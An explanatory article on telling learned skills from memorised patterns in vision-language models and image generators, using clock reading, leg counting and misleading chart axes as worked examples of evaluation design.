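# Testing whether multimodal models have learned a skill or memorised training patterns

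## What separates a learned skill from a memorised pattern

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of input or output, here mostly images and text. The most common type is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. A model can get a task right because it learned a procedure for the task, or because it gives the most common answer from training and that answer happens to be correct. Both usually produce the same output on ordinary examples, so evaluators need specially built tests to tell them apart.

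Clocks are a simple example of the difficulty. Watch advertisements have commonly shown 10:10 since the 1950s. *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* (Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues, 2017) found that people rated the same watches as more pleasant at 10:10 than at 11:30 or 8:20, which may explain the advertisers' choice. Clock pictures on the internet also tend to show 10:10, and *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (Fu, González and colleagues, 2025) describes image datasets as highly biased towards a few such times. A model that answered "10:10" to every picture would do well on shop photographs, and anyone who saw only its score would think it could read a clock. For *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), the FlagEval Team at the research institute BAAI deliberately avoided photographs of clocks at 10:10, but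 the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B still gave that time for 73% of the real clock photographs.

The training distribution is the mix of examples a model learned from, meaning which kinds occur and how often. Test items are in-distribution when they match the training examples in both kind and frequency, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ in some stated respect. A difference in frequency alone can make a test set OOD. For example, a model that learned from advertisements, where clocks usually show about 10:10, may have seen a clock at 4:50, but a test set with times spread evenly round the dial is still OOD for that model.

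### Four things called memorisation

Researchers use "memorisation" for several behaviours, and a test that catches one can miss another.

The narrowest form of memorisation is reproducing a training example. If a photograph of a clock and its caption were both in the training data, a model can return the stored answer without using the positions of the hands, and it may fail on a new photograph of the same clock.

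A model can default to a frequent answer without having stored any particular example. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image generators for pictures of three clocks without specifying a time. In 67% of the images, all three clocks showed 10:10. Cazzaniga distinguishes this repeated default from copying a single image, and a search for near-duplicates in the training data could miss it.

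A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training data but is not part of the skill. It is harder to notice than a default because the output changes with the input. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many such failures, including a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from cues such as a metal token visible on the scan, and it based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

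The last behaviour, working only on inputs close to the training examples, is the least like memorisation in the everyday sense, because the model may carry out something like the right procedure on those inputs. Fu and colleagues used the word "memorisation" for one such model, GPT-4.1, which read ordinary dials tolerably but went badly wrong when the hands were thinner and had arrowheads. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) uses a more neutral term, local generalisation, for handling new points from a known distribution, given a dense enough sample of it.

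### A skill needs a stated range

For these tests, a skill is a procedure that gives right answers across a stated range of cases. Unless the range is stated, there is no fixed answer to whether a model has the skill. A sceptic can produce a stranger clock (mirrored, melted, or with a 24-hour dial) and say the model never could tell the time, and a defender can reply that such clocks don't count. Once both ranges are stated, they can agree that someone who reads 12-hour dials but struggles with a 24-hour one has one skill and lacks a wider one.

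The range also has to be too large to list. A twelve-hour dial has 720 readings to the minute, so for one drawing of one clock, a table of 720 pictures gives perfect accuracy without any reading. If the dial, hands, camera angle and lighting vary, no table will cover every case. Chollet argued more generally in 2019 that developers with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can reach any level of skill at a fixed task, and that the score then hides how well the system copes with anything new. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, relative to its scope, prior knowledge and experience. Most tests of VLMs are less ambitious, but they also need to state their scope.

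Under this definition, a model can have a skill without using a human procedure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, count a general algorithm for addition as competence even if no person would use it, but not a giant lookup table of sums. To test for a skill, Geirhos and colleagues require a task with a well-defined intended solution. This rules out showing white noise to a model trained on photographs, because noise is out-of-distribution but has no right answer.

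### Why ordinary test accuracy cannot decide

Machine-learning researchers usually split a pool of examples at random, train on one part and test on the other. The test items are new, yet they come in the same mix as the training items, and that is where the trouble lies. Consider two functions of an image *x* that shows an animal:

- rule(*x*) = the number of legs visible in the image
- pattern(*x*) = the number of legs that kind of animal usually has

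The example comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, who point out that the two routes agree on a typical two-legged peacock and part company on a peacock with three legs. Call an image common if the usual number of legs is in view, and suppose that 95% of the test items are common. Let *q* be the share of the rare items that the pattern gets right anyway. Then

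accuracy of the pattern = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × *q*, which is at least 0.95.

A perfect counter scores 100%, which is at most five percentage points above a pattern follower that never counts. Real counters make mistakes, and one that is correct on 94% of all images, common and rare alike, scores below the pattern follower. On the rare images alone, the counter still scores 94%, while the pattern follower scores *q*, which may be close to zero. The rare images therefore provide the evidence of counting, but an average over the whole test hides it. A small test may not contain any rare images. Twenty images drawn at random have a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of including none. A larger test with the same mix gives a more precise average, but this doesn't help distinguish counting from recall unless the evaluator scores the rare images separately.

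Training data can also fit several rules equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with that layout, but did no better than chance when the positions changed. It could have classified the training pictures by the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). People expect the network to use shape, but the data didn't favour shape over the other two.

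The argument shows only that a model could get a high score by following patterns, so a model that scores 95% may actually be counting legs.

The difference matters in practice because rare inputs are often the ones people most need a model to handle. A gauge-reading model that reports the usual pressure is wrong when the pressure becomes dangerous. An X-ray classifier that relies on a token in one hospital's images can fail at another hospital. A robot that has adapted to the details of its simulator may fail in a real room, where its mistakes have physical consequences.

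### Rules and defaults in one model

The two functions are idealisations, and real models fall between them. Chollet described three degrees of generalisation: local, broad (covering a whole category of tasks, including situations the system's creators did not foresee) and extreme (covering entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones). Even within one narrow task, a model may follow the rule for some inputs and fall back on the default for others.

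A model may also have both a skill and a memorised pattern available for the same input. Wang and colleagues tested this by placing worked examples in the prompt, such as a five-legged dog or a two-legged parrot with the correct count. They balanced the answers so that no single number was a safe guess. Across five tasks that included counting, colour and shape, sixteen examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B, a large open VLM, by 27.2 percentage points on images that contradicted the usual answer, but by only 2.9 points on images that agreed with it. Examples in a prompt do not alter a model's parameters, so much of the ability must have been there already but overridden by something else.

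Their account treats the output as a weighted mixture of procedures. With just two procedures it comes to

P(answer) = *w* × P(answer | rule) + (1 − *w*) × P(answer | pattern),

where *w* is the weight on the rule. To take invented numbers, suppose counting gives the right answer for the three-legged peacock 90% of the time and recall never does. At *w* = 0.2 the model is right 18% of the time, and at *w* = 0.8 it is right 72% of the time, with no improvement in the counting itself. On this view the worked examples shift *w*.

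However, the same model lost 6.3 points on ordinary images in the counting task, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its unreliable counting. When the usual answer is correct, recalling it is more accurate than counting unreliably. The evidence for a hidden skill is also weaker in small models. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions had smaller and less selective gains, which suggests that the examples mostly taught them the format of the task.

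Experiments on models' internal components also support this, although they suggest that the default answer comes from the picture rather than from memory. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five VLMs recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is. The models mostly got the first question right. On the second, accuracy was between 18% and 56%, because they tended to report the colour in the picture. For cases in which a model had answered both questions correctly, the researchers then switched off between 2.5% and 4.8% of its attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input. This switched 68–96% of the answers about the usual colour to the visible colour, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the picture. *When Seeing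 Overrides Knowing* (2025) similarly describes some heads that strengthen the visual evidence and others that strengthen the stored fact, and shows that intervening on them can push the answer either way.

Remembered answers interfered when Wang and colleagues asked models about legs, while visible colours interfered when Lietzow and colleagues asked about usual colours. A plausible explanation is that the easier procedure tends to interfere with the harder one, and naming a visible colour is easy. The comparison is loose, though, because the two groups used different models and questions.

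The balance can also shift during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested text-only models on prompts of solved sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the sequence. After three solved sums, the next question might be 68 − 60, where the pattern gives 4 and arithmetic gives 8. The open model OLMo3-32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common datasets stayed stable throughout. If VLMs behave similarly, a test of one version of a model is weak evidence about the next version.

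### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a system does on a particular occasion. For example, a native English speaker who blurts out "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Noam Chomsky drew the distinction for language in 1965, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged researchers to apply it to machines. Millière and Rathkopf define competence in models without referring to knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions.

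Inferring competence from performance can fail in both directions, since a student can pass a test by cheating or fail it from anxiety despite being competent. Geirhos and colleagues argue that researchers should not credit a model with a higher ability when a shortcut would explain its result. Responding to this general attitude, Millière and Rathkopf argue that being suspicious only of successes is also a bias. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) holds that neither a single pass nor a failure proves whether a model has a capacity.

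Millière and Rathkopf list three obstacles that can hide competence in a language model. The test format may demand something beyond the skill being tested, the model may have too little computation before it must answer, or another mechanism may interfere. Their example of interference is small networks that learned modular addition (sums that wrap round, like hours on a clock). These networks had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still lowering their test scores. The scores rose once further training removed the memorised answers.

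The phrase "under ideal conditions" is a problem because someone defending a claim of competence can excuse any failure by inventing another obstacle. Firestone's examples suggest naming the obstacle, removing it, and testing again. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported, so clumsy hands better explain the dropping. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language instead. Nim never acquired its grammar, which made the case for a missing competence much stronger.

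Removing an obstacle from a test can also reveal the answer. In Cazzaniga's study, the image generator MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10, whether the prompt gave the times in digits or described the position of each hand in words. With a drawing of the correct dials attached, it got all nine images right. The model can evidently draw hands at other angles, but this result doesn't show whether it can work out the correct angles for 2:35, because the drawing supplied them.

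## A complete example: reading analogue clocks

An analogue clock shows the time through two angles. Measured clockwise from the 12, a clock at *h* hours and *m* minutes has

- its hour hand at 30*h* + *m*/2 degrees
- its minute hand at 6*m* degrees

To read an analogue clock, a person or model has to find the hands, tell which is which, judge where each one points and turn the two directions into a time. Mistakes at different steps can produce errors of very different sizes. At 3:30 the hour hand is at 105° and the minute hand at 180°. A reader who judges both directions perfectly but swaps the hands gets about 6:18, which is nearly three hours out. If the reader identifies the hands correctly but places the minute hand 6° too far round, the result is 3:31.

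A reader can catch swapped hands by checking that the hour hand's position between two numerals agrees with the minute hand. If 3:30 is misread as 6:18, for example, the supposed hour hand points straight at the 6, when it should be 9° past it. *It's About Time* (2021) describes a specialist clock-reading program that failed to make this check. On a clock whose hands looked similar in length, it read 10:31 as 6:51, although at 6:51 the hour hand would be close to the 7. In a deliberately small test, *Lost in Time* (2025) found that general-purpose models also had difficulty with the positions of the hands, though Gemini 2.0 made smaller errors than the others.

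### GPT-4.1 on three kinds of clock

In May 2025 Fu and colleagues started from the idea that models can't read clocks because their training pictures show too few different times. They drew clocks covering every possible time and used some of them to fine-tune (train further) a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model's answers were scattered far from the correct times before fine-tuning, but afterwards it read new clocks in the same drawing style fairly accurately. The improvement could be explained by an earlier lack of examples, but it doesn't show what the model learned from the new ones.

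GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, could read these clocks without fine-tuning, probably because its training data included more of them. Fu and colleagues therefore made two altered sets. One had dials bent out of shape, like the melting watches in Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and the other had thinner hands with arrowheads. Both changes alter the look of a clock but not the time it shows (a same-answer variant), so a model that can tell the time should still read the clocks correctly. GPT-4.1 read 150 random times from each set. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 300 other examples from each set and tested it again on the same 150.

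| Clocks | Mean error before fine-tuning | Mean error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 232 s | 34 s | 85% |
| Distorted dial | 1,381 s | 784 s | 43% |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 3,727 s | 2,894 s | 22% |

New hands raised the average error from about four minutes to just over an hour, far more than the bent dial did, even though the bent dial looks like the bigger change.

### Where the error came from

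Fu and colleagues went through the answers for the modified hands and sorted them by whether the model had mixed up the hands' roles. It had done so in 45 images and not in 99. They left out the other six because they couldn't tell what had gone wrong. The mean error was 10,089 seconds for the confused images and 882 seconds for the rest, so the share of the total error that comes from confusion is

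(45 × 10,089) / (45 × 10,089 + 99 × 882) ≈ 84%.

Fewer than a third of the images therefore account for most of the error. On the ordinary clocks, the model never confused the hands in 150 attempts.

The six excluded images make little difference. The overall mean error of 3,727 seconds covers all 150 clocks, so subtracting the total error of the other 144 leaves an average of about 2,950 seconds for each of the six. Confusion accounts for between 81% and 84% of the total error, depending on which group all six are added to.

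A mean error in seconds exaggerates some mistakes, however. Swapping the hands on a clock at a random time produces an average error of about three hours, or 10,800 seconds. The mean error of 10,089 seconds for the confused images is therefore roughly what swapping the hands would produce, however well the model judged their directions, and the overall mean mostly reflects how many swaps there were.

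Clock times also wrap round. If a clock shows 1:02 and the model answers 12:58, the answer is four minutes out on the dial, but plain subtraction gives an error of almost twelve hours. Fu and colleagues express times as seconds from 3,600 to 46,799 and don't mention correcting for this. Judging by their results, they probably did, since random swaps would otherwise give an average error of about four hours, or 14,400 seconds.

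Swapping the hands explains only part of GPT-4.1's error. On the 99 clocks where it didn't swap them, its mean error was still nearly four times that on ordinary clocks. Its reading of the hour hand was off by 7.3° on average, compared with 2.4° on ordinary clocks, and its reading of the minute hand by 5.8°, compared with 1.6°.

One possible reason is that the direction of a thin hand with an arrowhead is harder to see. To check, Fu and colleagues drew 60 pictures of an ordinary hour hand alone, one for each minute mark, and another 60 of the modified hand. They asked GPT-4.1 which mark the hand pointed at. Its average error was 6.5° for the ordinary hand and 8.1° for the modified one. The model could evidently still read the modified hand, and a difference of 1.6° is too small to explain the large drop in performance on complete clocks. Fu and colleagues suggest that when the model has trouble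 with one part of a picture, it gets worse at other parts that it could otherwise handle.

The control used one hand at a time, so it cannot rule out a perceptual explanation. Three thin hands that meet in the middle of a dial may be harder to tell apart than three hands of clearly different widths.

### Did GPT-4.1 memorise patterns?

Fu and colleagues concluded that the model had memorised patterns from its training set and had not learned to tell the time. Their more specific claim, that it relied too much on the thickness of the hands to tell them apart, has better support. Thickness is a good cue on ordinary clocks, where the hour hand is usually thicker, but it isn't part of the skill, so relying on it is a shortcut. When Fu and colleagues changed the thickness, the model went from swapping the hands in none of 150 cases to swapping them in 45 of 144.

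Even so, thickness was probably not the only cue. A model with no other way to tell the hour hand from the minute hand would swap them about half the time. GPT-4.1 swapped them in 31% of cases, so it presumably used length or something else in some of the others. Its answers were also within 15 minutes of the correct time, on average, on 99 clocks with unusual hands, and it's hard to see how a model that only matched pictures to stored times could do that. The results fit better with a model that has a procedure for reading clocks but relies on a poor cue for one step.

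A sharper experiment would reverse the thickness cue instead of weakening it, by drawing a thin hour hand and a thick minute hand at their normal lengths. The model would then swap the hands nearly every time if it relied on thickness, and hardly ever if it relied on length.

The fine-tuning result is also weaker evidence than it appears. Fu and colleagues describe the model as struggling to transfer what it had learned to other types of clock. However, the fine-tuning included 300 clocks with the modified hands, so the remaining error of 2,894 seconds doesn't measure transfer. Measuring transfer would have required fine-tuning on ordinary clocks only. The result is in some ways more surprising than a failure to transfer, because examples of the modified clocks helped the model read those clocks much less than examples of ordinary clocks helped it read ordinary ones. The model may have needed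 more than 300 examples, or the difficulty may be one that more examples don't easily fix.

These results all come from one model and one style of computer-drawn clock. Fu and colleagues assumed that people would read the altered clocks without difficulty and reported no human scores.

Tests on photographs lead to a different conclusion about how much hand swaps matter. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Get It Right*, collected 12,483 images of clocks in real scenes, from wristwatches to clock towers, and labelled the times by hand. They scored three open models on 5,247 of the images, first in the normal way and then counting an answer as correct if it matched the time read with the hour and minute hands swapped.

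| Model | Correct | Correct if swaps count | Correct after training | Correct after training if swaps count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 1.4% | 2.0% | 45.8% | 48.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.1% | 3.1% | 34.2% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.0% | 7.3% | 20.3% | 22.8% |

Counting answers that swap the two hands as correct raises accuracy by between 0.6 and 2.9 percentage points, so clean swaps account for very few of the failures. Choi and colleagues still see widespread confusion between the hands, and point out that Llama's accuracy on the minutes alone rises from 8.6% to 16.9% when swaps count. Guessing would produce about the same rise. They accept answers within two minutes of the correct one, so a random answer is right 5 times in 60, or 8.3% of the time, and accepting a second answer roughly doubles that.

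The two results are compatible. GPT-4.1 judged directions well on clean drawings, so a swap was often its only error. The open models made so many other errors on photographs that fixing the swaps alone would rarely correct an answer. Choi and colleagues' method also misses any swap that comes with a second mistake, so its count of swaps is a lower limit. The apparent size of the problem also depends on the measure, since swaps accounted for 84% of GPT-4.1's error in seconds but affected only 31% of the images.

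### Trouble seeing where a hand points

A competing explanation is that the errors come from perception. According to synthsentience, in *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels on the scale, but much less well when it stops short. The model then has to extend the line to find the label, and often gets this wrong. An hour hand usually ends well inside the ring of numerals, so it should be harder to read than a minute hand.

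Some of Fu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. GPT-4.1 made its largest angular errors on the hour hand and its smallest on the second hand, with both ordinary and modified hands, and Fu and colleagues also suggest that length may be the reason. The average hour-hand error looks like a mixture of correct hours and whole-hour mistakes. For instance, if the model misread 12 of 150 ordinary clocks by one hour and got the hour right on the rest, the average error would be exactly the reported 2.4°. Slightly misjudging the position of a short hand near a numeral could easily cause such a mistake.

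It can't explain the swaps, though, or why the modified hands caused so many more of them. Fu and colleagues changed the width and shape of the hands but don't report changing their length, so the hour hand presumably stopped short of the numerals in both sets.

Models have the same difficulty with other instruments. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* tested 18 models on MeasureBench, a set of 2,442 questions about instruments such as clocks, pressure gauges, rulers and electricity meters. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 30.2% of the real photographs correctly. It gave the correct unit 96% of the time, so it generally recognised the instrument. Step-by-step instructions for reading each type of instrument raised its score by only 1.6 points. On an electricity meter with five small dials, three models described the correct procedure and then misread almost every pointer.

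These models could state the rule but couldn't make the accurate measurements it requires. Whether they lack the skill depends on how we define it. A person who knows how clocks work but can't make out the hands still knows how to tell the time. But when a model's whole task is to read a picture, locating the hands is surely part of the skill.

Correct answers can be misleading in the same way. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read a measuring cylinder, it misjudged the divisions of the scale and then made a second mistake that happened to cancel out the first. An evaluator who looked only at the final number would have marked the answer correct.

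### The same time in a different light

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined perception more directly in *State Beyond Appearance*. They generated clocks and simple gauges by computer so they could keep a dial's reading fixed while changing the camera angle, lighting, reflections and blur. They also made pairs of dials that looked alike but had slightly different readings, such as 12:00 and 12:01. A model that reads dials well should ignore changes in appearance and notice small changes in the hands.

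| Model | Exact time, mild variation | Exact time, changed view and light | Within 5 minutes, mild variation | Within 5 minutes, changed view and light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 20.1% | 16.1% | 63.6% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.3% | 3.1% | 41.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5.1% | 2.0% | 40.4% | 17.2% |

Molmo2 seems to hold up fairly well on exact times, but the share of its answers within five minutes falls by more than half. The other two models' exact scores start so low that they have little room to fall. Confusion between hands cannot explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on the gauges, because each gauge has only one pointer. The model read just 13.8% of them correctly, and 8.7% when the view and light changed.

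Hu and colleagues then looked at the features inside Qwen3-VL-4B, meaning the lists of numbers into which its visual part converts each image. If the features tracked the time, pictures of the same time would lie close together whatever the lighting, and pictures of the next minute would form a separate group nearby. They used two measures:

- Recall@1 is the share of images whose nearest neighbour shows exactly the same reading. It was 77%.
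- The silhouette score compares how close an image is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means that the groups overlap. It was 0.07.

They conclude that the features reflect superficial appearance more than the state of the dial. The low silhouette score supports this, but the 77% fits it less well. If the nearest image usually shows the same time, the features contain a good deal of information about the time, even though the model names the exact time in at most 5% of cases. Some of the failure may therefore come later, when the model turns features into an answer. The comparison is rough, because finding a match among a limited set of images is easier than naming one of 720 times.

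The training results give some support to both views. Hu and colleagues trained the visual part of the model to represent images of the same reading more similarly than images of different readings, which raised Recall@1 to 90% and the silhouette score to 0.34. That stage alone increased exact accuracy on clocks with altered viewpoint and lighting from 2.0% to 7.0%. Accuracy rose to 20.0% after two more stages, which taught the model to work through a reading step by step and then rewarded answers for being close.

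The improved model's accuracy on MeasureBench's photographs of real dials also rose, from 12.0% to 28.5%, although its last stage of training had included 1,273 real dial images. The training broadened the skill, but accuracy on clocks still fell from 37.4% to 20.0% when the view and light changed, even though neither affects the time shown.

### The pull of 10:10

When a model can't see the hands clearly, its answer can reveal what it learned from its training data. If the errors came from poor perception alone, we would expect them to spread around the correct time, but on MeasureBench many of them were the same answer, 10:10. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave that answer for 73% of the real photographs and 50.7% of the computer-drawn clocks. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* spread the times on the drawn clocks evenly round the dial, so 10:10 should be correct for about one in 720 of them.

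Other models defaulted to 10:10 at different rates. GPT-5 gave that answer for 20.3% of the real clocks and 6.3% of the drawn ones. Llama 4 Scout never gave it for a real clock, but was right on only 8.2% of real dials of all kinds. A low rate of 10:10 answers is therefore no evidence that a model can read clocks, although a high rate is good evidence of a default.

The FlagEval Team also trained the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,900 drawn instruments, including clocks with evenly spread times. They used reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model when its own attempts are correct. Before training, the model answered 10:10 for 23.7% of real clocks; afterwards, it did so for 3.4%. The reported percentages all fit a total of 118 photographs, so the number of 10:10 answers fell from 28 to 4. Accuracy on all real instruments changed much less, rising from 14.6% to 19.7%.

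Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers, did worse on the same drawings. Accuracy on drawn instruments rose from 10.9% to 29.7%, but accuracy on real photographs dropped to 12.5%. Testing only on new drawings would have shown accuracy nearly tripling and missed the decline on photographs.

Image generators also default to 10:10, which helps to separate this default from poor perception, because they start from a written request and have no clock hands to misread. In Cazzaniga's study of October 2026, most pictures showed 10:10 when the prompt gave no time. He also asked 20 current generators for clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. They still drew 25% of the dials at 10:10, and got all three clocks right in 34% of the images. Describing the positions of the hands in words didn't help. In a few images from a pilot, the generator printed the requested time on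 the dial as text and left the hands at 10:10.

Two of the 20 models, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst, drew every requested time correctly, but Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 drew 10:10 on every dial unless they had a reference drawing.

Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, reported similar rates in November. They varied the requested time and counted how many of the readable clocks showed 10:10:

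| Generator | Readable clocks at 10:10 |
|---|---|
| Flux.2 | 48.0% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 47.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 33.7% |
| Flux.1 | 26.2% |

These figures leave out unreadable clocks, and most of the generators are older than Cazzaniga's, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

The generators may have seen too many pictures of 10:10, the time clocks usually show in advertisements. Cazzaniga considers this plausible but notes that his experiment didn't test it. Balancing the training data may not fix the problem by itself, though. Güzelant and colleagues fine-tuned an old generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on 10,406 clocks among which 10:10 was rarer than the average time. When the requested time was written as text, the model placed both hands within 6° of the right positions in fewer than 1% of images. When the time was given as a pair of angles, it succeeded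 in 63–78%, depending on who or what read the clocks. The training images were the same in both cases, so balanced data wasn't enough while the model had no good way to connect the words "7:15" with the directions of two hands.

### How far models have come

ClockBench, a test by Alek Safar, has the longest record of progress on clock reading. It has 180 clocks, and models must also recognise when a clock shows an impossible time. When it launched in September 2025, the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly and people read 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Models did worst on clocks with Roman numerals, reading 3.2% correctly. When a model read the time correctly, it almost always correctly answered follow-up questions about adding hours or changing time zones, so arithmetic was not the obstacle.

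Roman numerals needn't remain an obstacle either. The Llama model that Choi and colleagues trained on real photographs scored 46.8% on clocks with Roman numerals and 48.2% on those with Arabic ones, but only 36.2% on dials without numerals and 28% on wristwatches.

By spring 2026, the best model scored just over 50% on ClockBench, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A copy of the leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page shows a top score of only 39.4%, for Qwen3-VL 235B, but this copy is probably older because it lists no model newer than Gemini 3 Pro. ClockBench's full set of images is private, so the improvement is less likely to come from training on the test itself.

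Longer reasoning also did little to help leaderboard scores at that stage. The version of Qwen3-VL 235B that answers directly scored 39.4%, while the version that reasons first scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. A good ClockBench score also doesn't guarantee a good score on other tests. Qwen3-VL 235B named the exact time on only 5.4% of Hu and colleagues' clocks, even with mild variation in view and light. Different clocks and stricter marking probably both contribute to the difference, and neither score alone establishes how well the model reads clocks in general.

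For newer models the two studies of image generators offer indirect evidence, because both used AI models to read the clocks. Güzelant and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 for their results on ClockBench, and added the specialist program from *It's About Time*. They compared the readings with the times that their own generator was supposed to draw:

| Reader | Match at quarter-hours | Match at times not on a five-minute mark |
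|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| Specialist program | 77.7% | 77.6% |

The specialist's steady score suggests that the generator drew both kinds of time equally well, and that the two general models were worse at reading the unusual ones. They may be biased towards common times, as earlier models were towards 10:10. A simpler possibility is that they round to the nearest five minutes. Rounding wouldn't affect a reading of 7:15, but it would change 7:13 to 7:15, which puts the minute hand 12° out, twice the permitted error.

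Cazzaniga used still newer readers, pairing GPT-6.1 with either Claude Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. The readers didn't know which times he had requested, and the two in each pair put 96–97% of the dials in the same category. Two models can share a mistake, so the 243 dials that GPT 2.5 Flare drew on request are better evidence that the readings were accurate. In the final readings, every one of these dials had its minute hand within five minutes of the requested time and its hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. Readers that guessed, or fell back on 10:10, could not have matched 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 so consistently.

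The best models of late 2026 can therefore read a plain dial, seen from the front, with reasonable precision. But Cazzaniga's prompts specified a short, thick hour hand and a long, thin minute hand, so these models had the same cue that GPT-4.1 seems to have relied on. His results don't show how well they would read clocks with the thin, arrow-headed hands that GPT-4.1 failed on.

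## Choosing what to change in the task

Thin clock hands were a revealing test of GPT-4.1 because they weakened a likely shortcut without changing the skill. Evaluators can look for changes like this on purpose:

1. Write down the skill as a series of steps.
2. List the features of the input that should affect the answer, and those that should not.
3. Name the pattern the model might be using instead, precisely enough to predict its answers.
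4. Choose a change for which the skill and the pattern predict different answers.

If researchers make the task stranger without first naming the pattern they think the model memorised, a fall in accuracy shows that the change mattered, but not why.

### A bar chart whose axis doesn't start at zero

Suppose the task is to work out how many times larger one bar's value is than another's. A careful reader follows the top of each bar across to the axis, reads off the two values and divides. The answer depends on the numbers on the axis but not on the colour of the bars. A plausible shortcut is to compare the bars' drawn heights and ignore the axis.

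If the values are *a* and *b* and the axis starts at *s*, the drawn heights are in proportion to *a* − *s* and *b* − *s*. The two procedures therefore give

- skill: *b* / *a*
- pattern: (*b* − *s*) / (*a* − *s*)

These agree whenever *s* = 0, so no number of ordinary bar charts will separate them. Recolouring the bars won't either, because neither procedure uses colour. Moving the start of the axis does:

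| Chart | Axis starts at | Values | Correct ratio | Ratio of drawn heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 and 60 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 40 | 50 and 60 | 1.2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 and 20 | 2 | 2 |

Charts A and B look different but have the same answer. Charts B and C can have identical bars and differ only in the numbers along the axis, yet their answers differ. A model that compares heights gets A and C right and answers 2 for B. Answering 2 is better evidence of the shortcut than any other wrong answer, which might only mean that the model misread the axis numbers. The evaluator should also leave out any values printed above the bars, since a model could answer by reading those.

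For *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) built 800 pairs of charts on this principle. The charts in each pair show the same data but differ in one design choice, and the correct answer comes from the data table. In 100 of the pairs, one bar chart has a shortened axis and the other does not. One pair shows the revenues of Manchester United and Liverpool FC, which differ by about 15%, so the correct answer is option 3 on a seven-point scale however tall the bars look.

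Shortening the axis moved Qwen3-VL-8B's answers an average of 0.66 points further from the correct option, and GPT-4o's 0.38 points. It made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that model probably wasn't just comparing heights. Turning an axis upside down had a larger effect, moving the answers of eight of the ten models, all from 2024 or 2025, about two points or more away from the correct option. This suggests that these eight models judged a trend by whether the line went up or down on the page.

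### Kinds of variant

| Kind of change | Example | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New look, same answer | The same time on a clock with different hands | Whether irrelevant features affect the answer | A model that ignores the picture passes |
| Small change, new answer | New numbers on a chart's axis | Whether the model uses a feature that matters | A model that reacts to any edit can look sensitive |
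| Contradiction of a known fact | A dog with five legs | Whether the model reports what is there or what is usual | The model may take the oddity for a drawing error |
| New rule in the prompt | A card game with new values for the face cards | Whether the model can apply a rule it hasn't practised | Trouble following instructions looks like memorisation |
| New combination of familiar parts | A cyan cube, after training on cyan cones and green cubes | Whether the model learned the parts separately | Combined items often contain more parts, which makes them harder anyway |
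| Larger or longer case | Forty objects to count instead of ten | Whether the procedure works beyond the training range | Small errors add up even if the procedure is right |
| Removal of needed information | The question without its picture | Whether the question needs the picture | A model that can guess may still look when it has a picture |

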